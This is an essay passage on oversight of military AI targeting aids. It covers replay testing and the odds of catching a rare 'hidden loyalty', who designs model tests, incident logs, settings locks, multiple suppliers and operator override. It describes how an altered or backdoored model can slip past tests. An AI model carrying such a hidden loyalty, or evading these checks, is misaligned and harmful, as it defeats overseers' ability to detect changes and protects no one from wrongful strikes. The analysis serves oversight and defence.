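Independent testing works well against changes that affect many contacts. An inspector could find the altered ship in the thought experiment by running the same recorded contacts through both aids and comparing the results. If the update changes the ranking of 1 contact in 100, the chance that 300 replayed contacts all match is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a hidden loyalty affects only 1 contact in a million, 300 replays have a 0.03% chance of including an affected contact, and even a million replays would miss it more than a third of the time. To find a change that rare, testers need to know which kinds of contact to test or have a way to inspect the model itself. Language models are also harder to test because they can give different answers to the same question, so a single mismatch does not prove that an aid was altered.

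Tests also depend on who designs them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the tests of each new Claude model compare its behaviour with that of earlier models and with human answers, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises them. The tests are therefore independent of the supplier but not of the Pentagon, where officials who want a more aggressive model could pass one that an outside examiner would reject.

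Without records, nobody can work out afterwards which choices about a system, such as its threshold or training data, affected a decision. Investigators may not even know whether AI was involved. According to Hehir, the Pentagon could not say whether it had used AI in certain 2024 strikes in Iraq. She campaigns for binding rules on military AI and gives the admission a single sentence, so the Pentagon's exact words might leave a different impression.

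A useful log would record the aid's version and settings, the data it received, what it displayed and in what order, what the operator opened, and the decision with its time. The tapes from USS Vincennes held much of this, though not the data from the captain's own console. Even a detailed log can show that a model ranked a school first without showing why. Logs also help the public only if someone outside the chain of command can read them, and the Pentagon's unpublished report on Minab suggests that such access is not guaranteed. The Senate is considering a bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

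Locking the settings would have stopped the engineer who changed the weights on his own. A force can set an aid to refuse any change without two officers' electronic signatures. But a threshold that suits a quiet patrol can be badly wrong in a battle, so a lock that takes days to open would also cause harm. Letting a commander change the threshold quickly is better, provided the aid records the change and shows it to the crew. A lock is also less useful for a language model, because each new version replaces the whole model and the officers who sign for it cannot read what has changed as they could with a list of weights.

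Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one of them to control or withhold an aid, and lets a force compare the aids' answers. The comparison helps more if the aids' errors are independent. If two aids each miss 5% of attackers independently, both will miss only 0.25%. If half of each aid's misses come from a faulty database they share, both will miss at least 2.5%, ten times as many. A second supplier working from the same outdated record would probably also have listed the school in Minab as a military site. Competition can also make suppliers' scrutiny a weaker safeguard, because a government with many suppliers can choose the one that asks the least about how its aid will be used.

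Armed forces tend to rely most on the operator's right to override the aid. This protects against a bad recommendation only if the operator recognises it in time, so it does not help when the aid ranks a dangerous contact fortieth or gives a contact a wrong label that looks normal. The right to override would be more useful if the operator could also switch to a plain list of contacts in order of distance, and see when the settings were last changed and who approved the change. A captain could check the date before a watch, when he has minutes to spare, and treat an unfamiliar ranking with more suspicion if the settings had changed recently.
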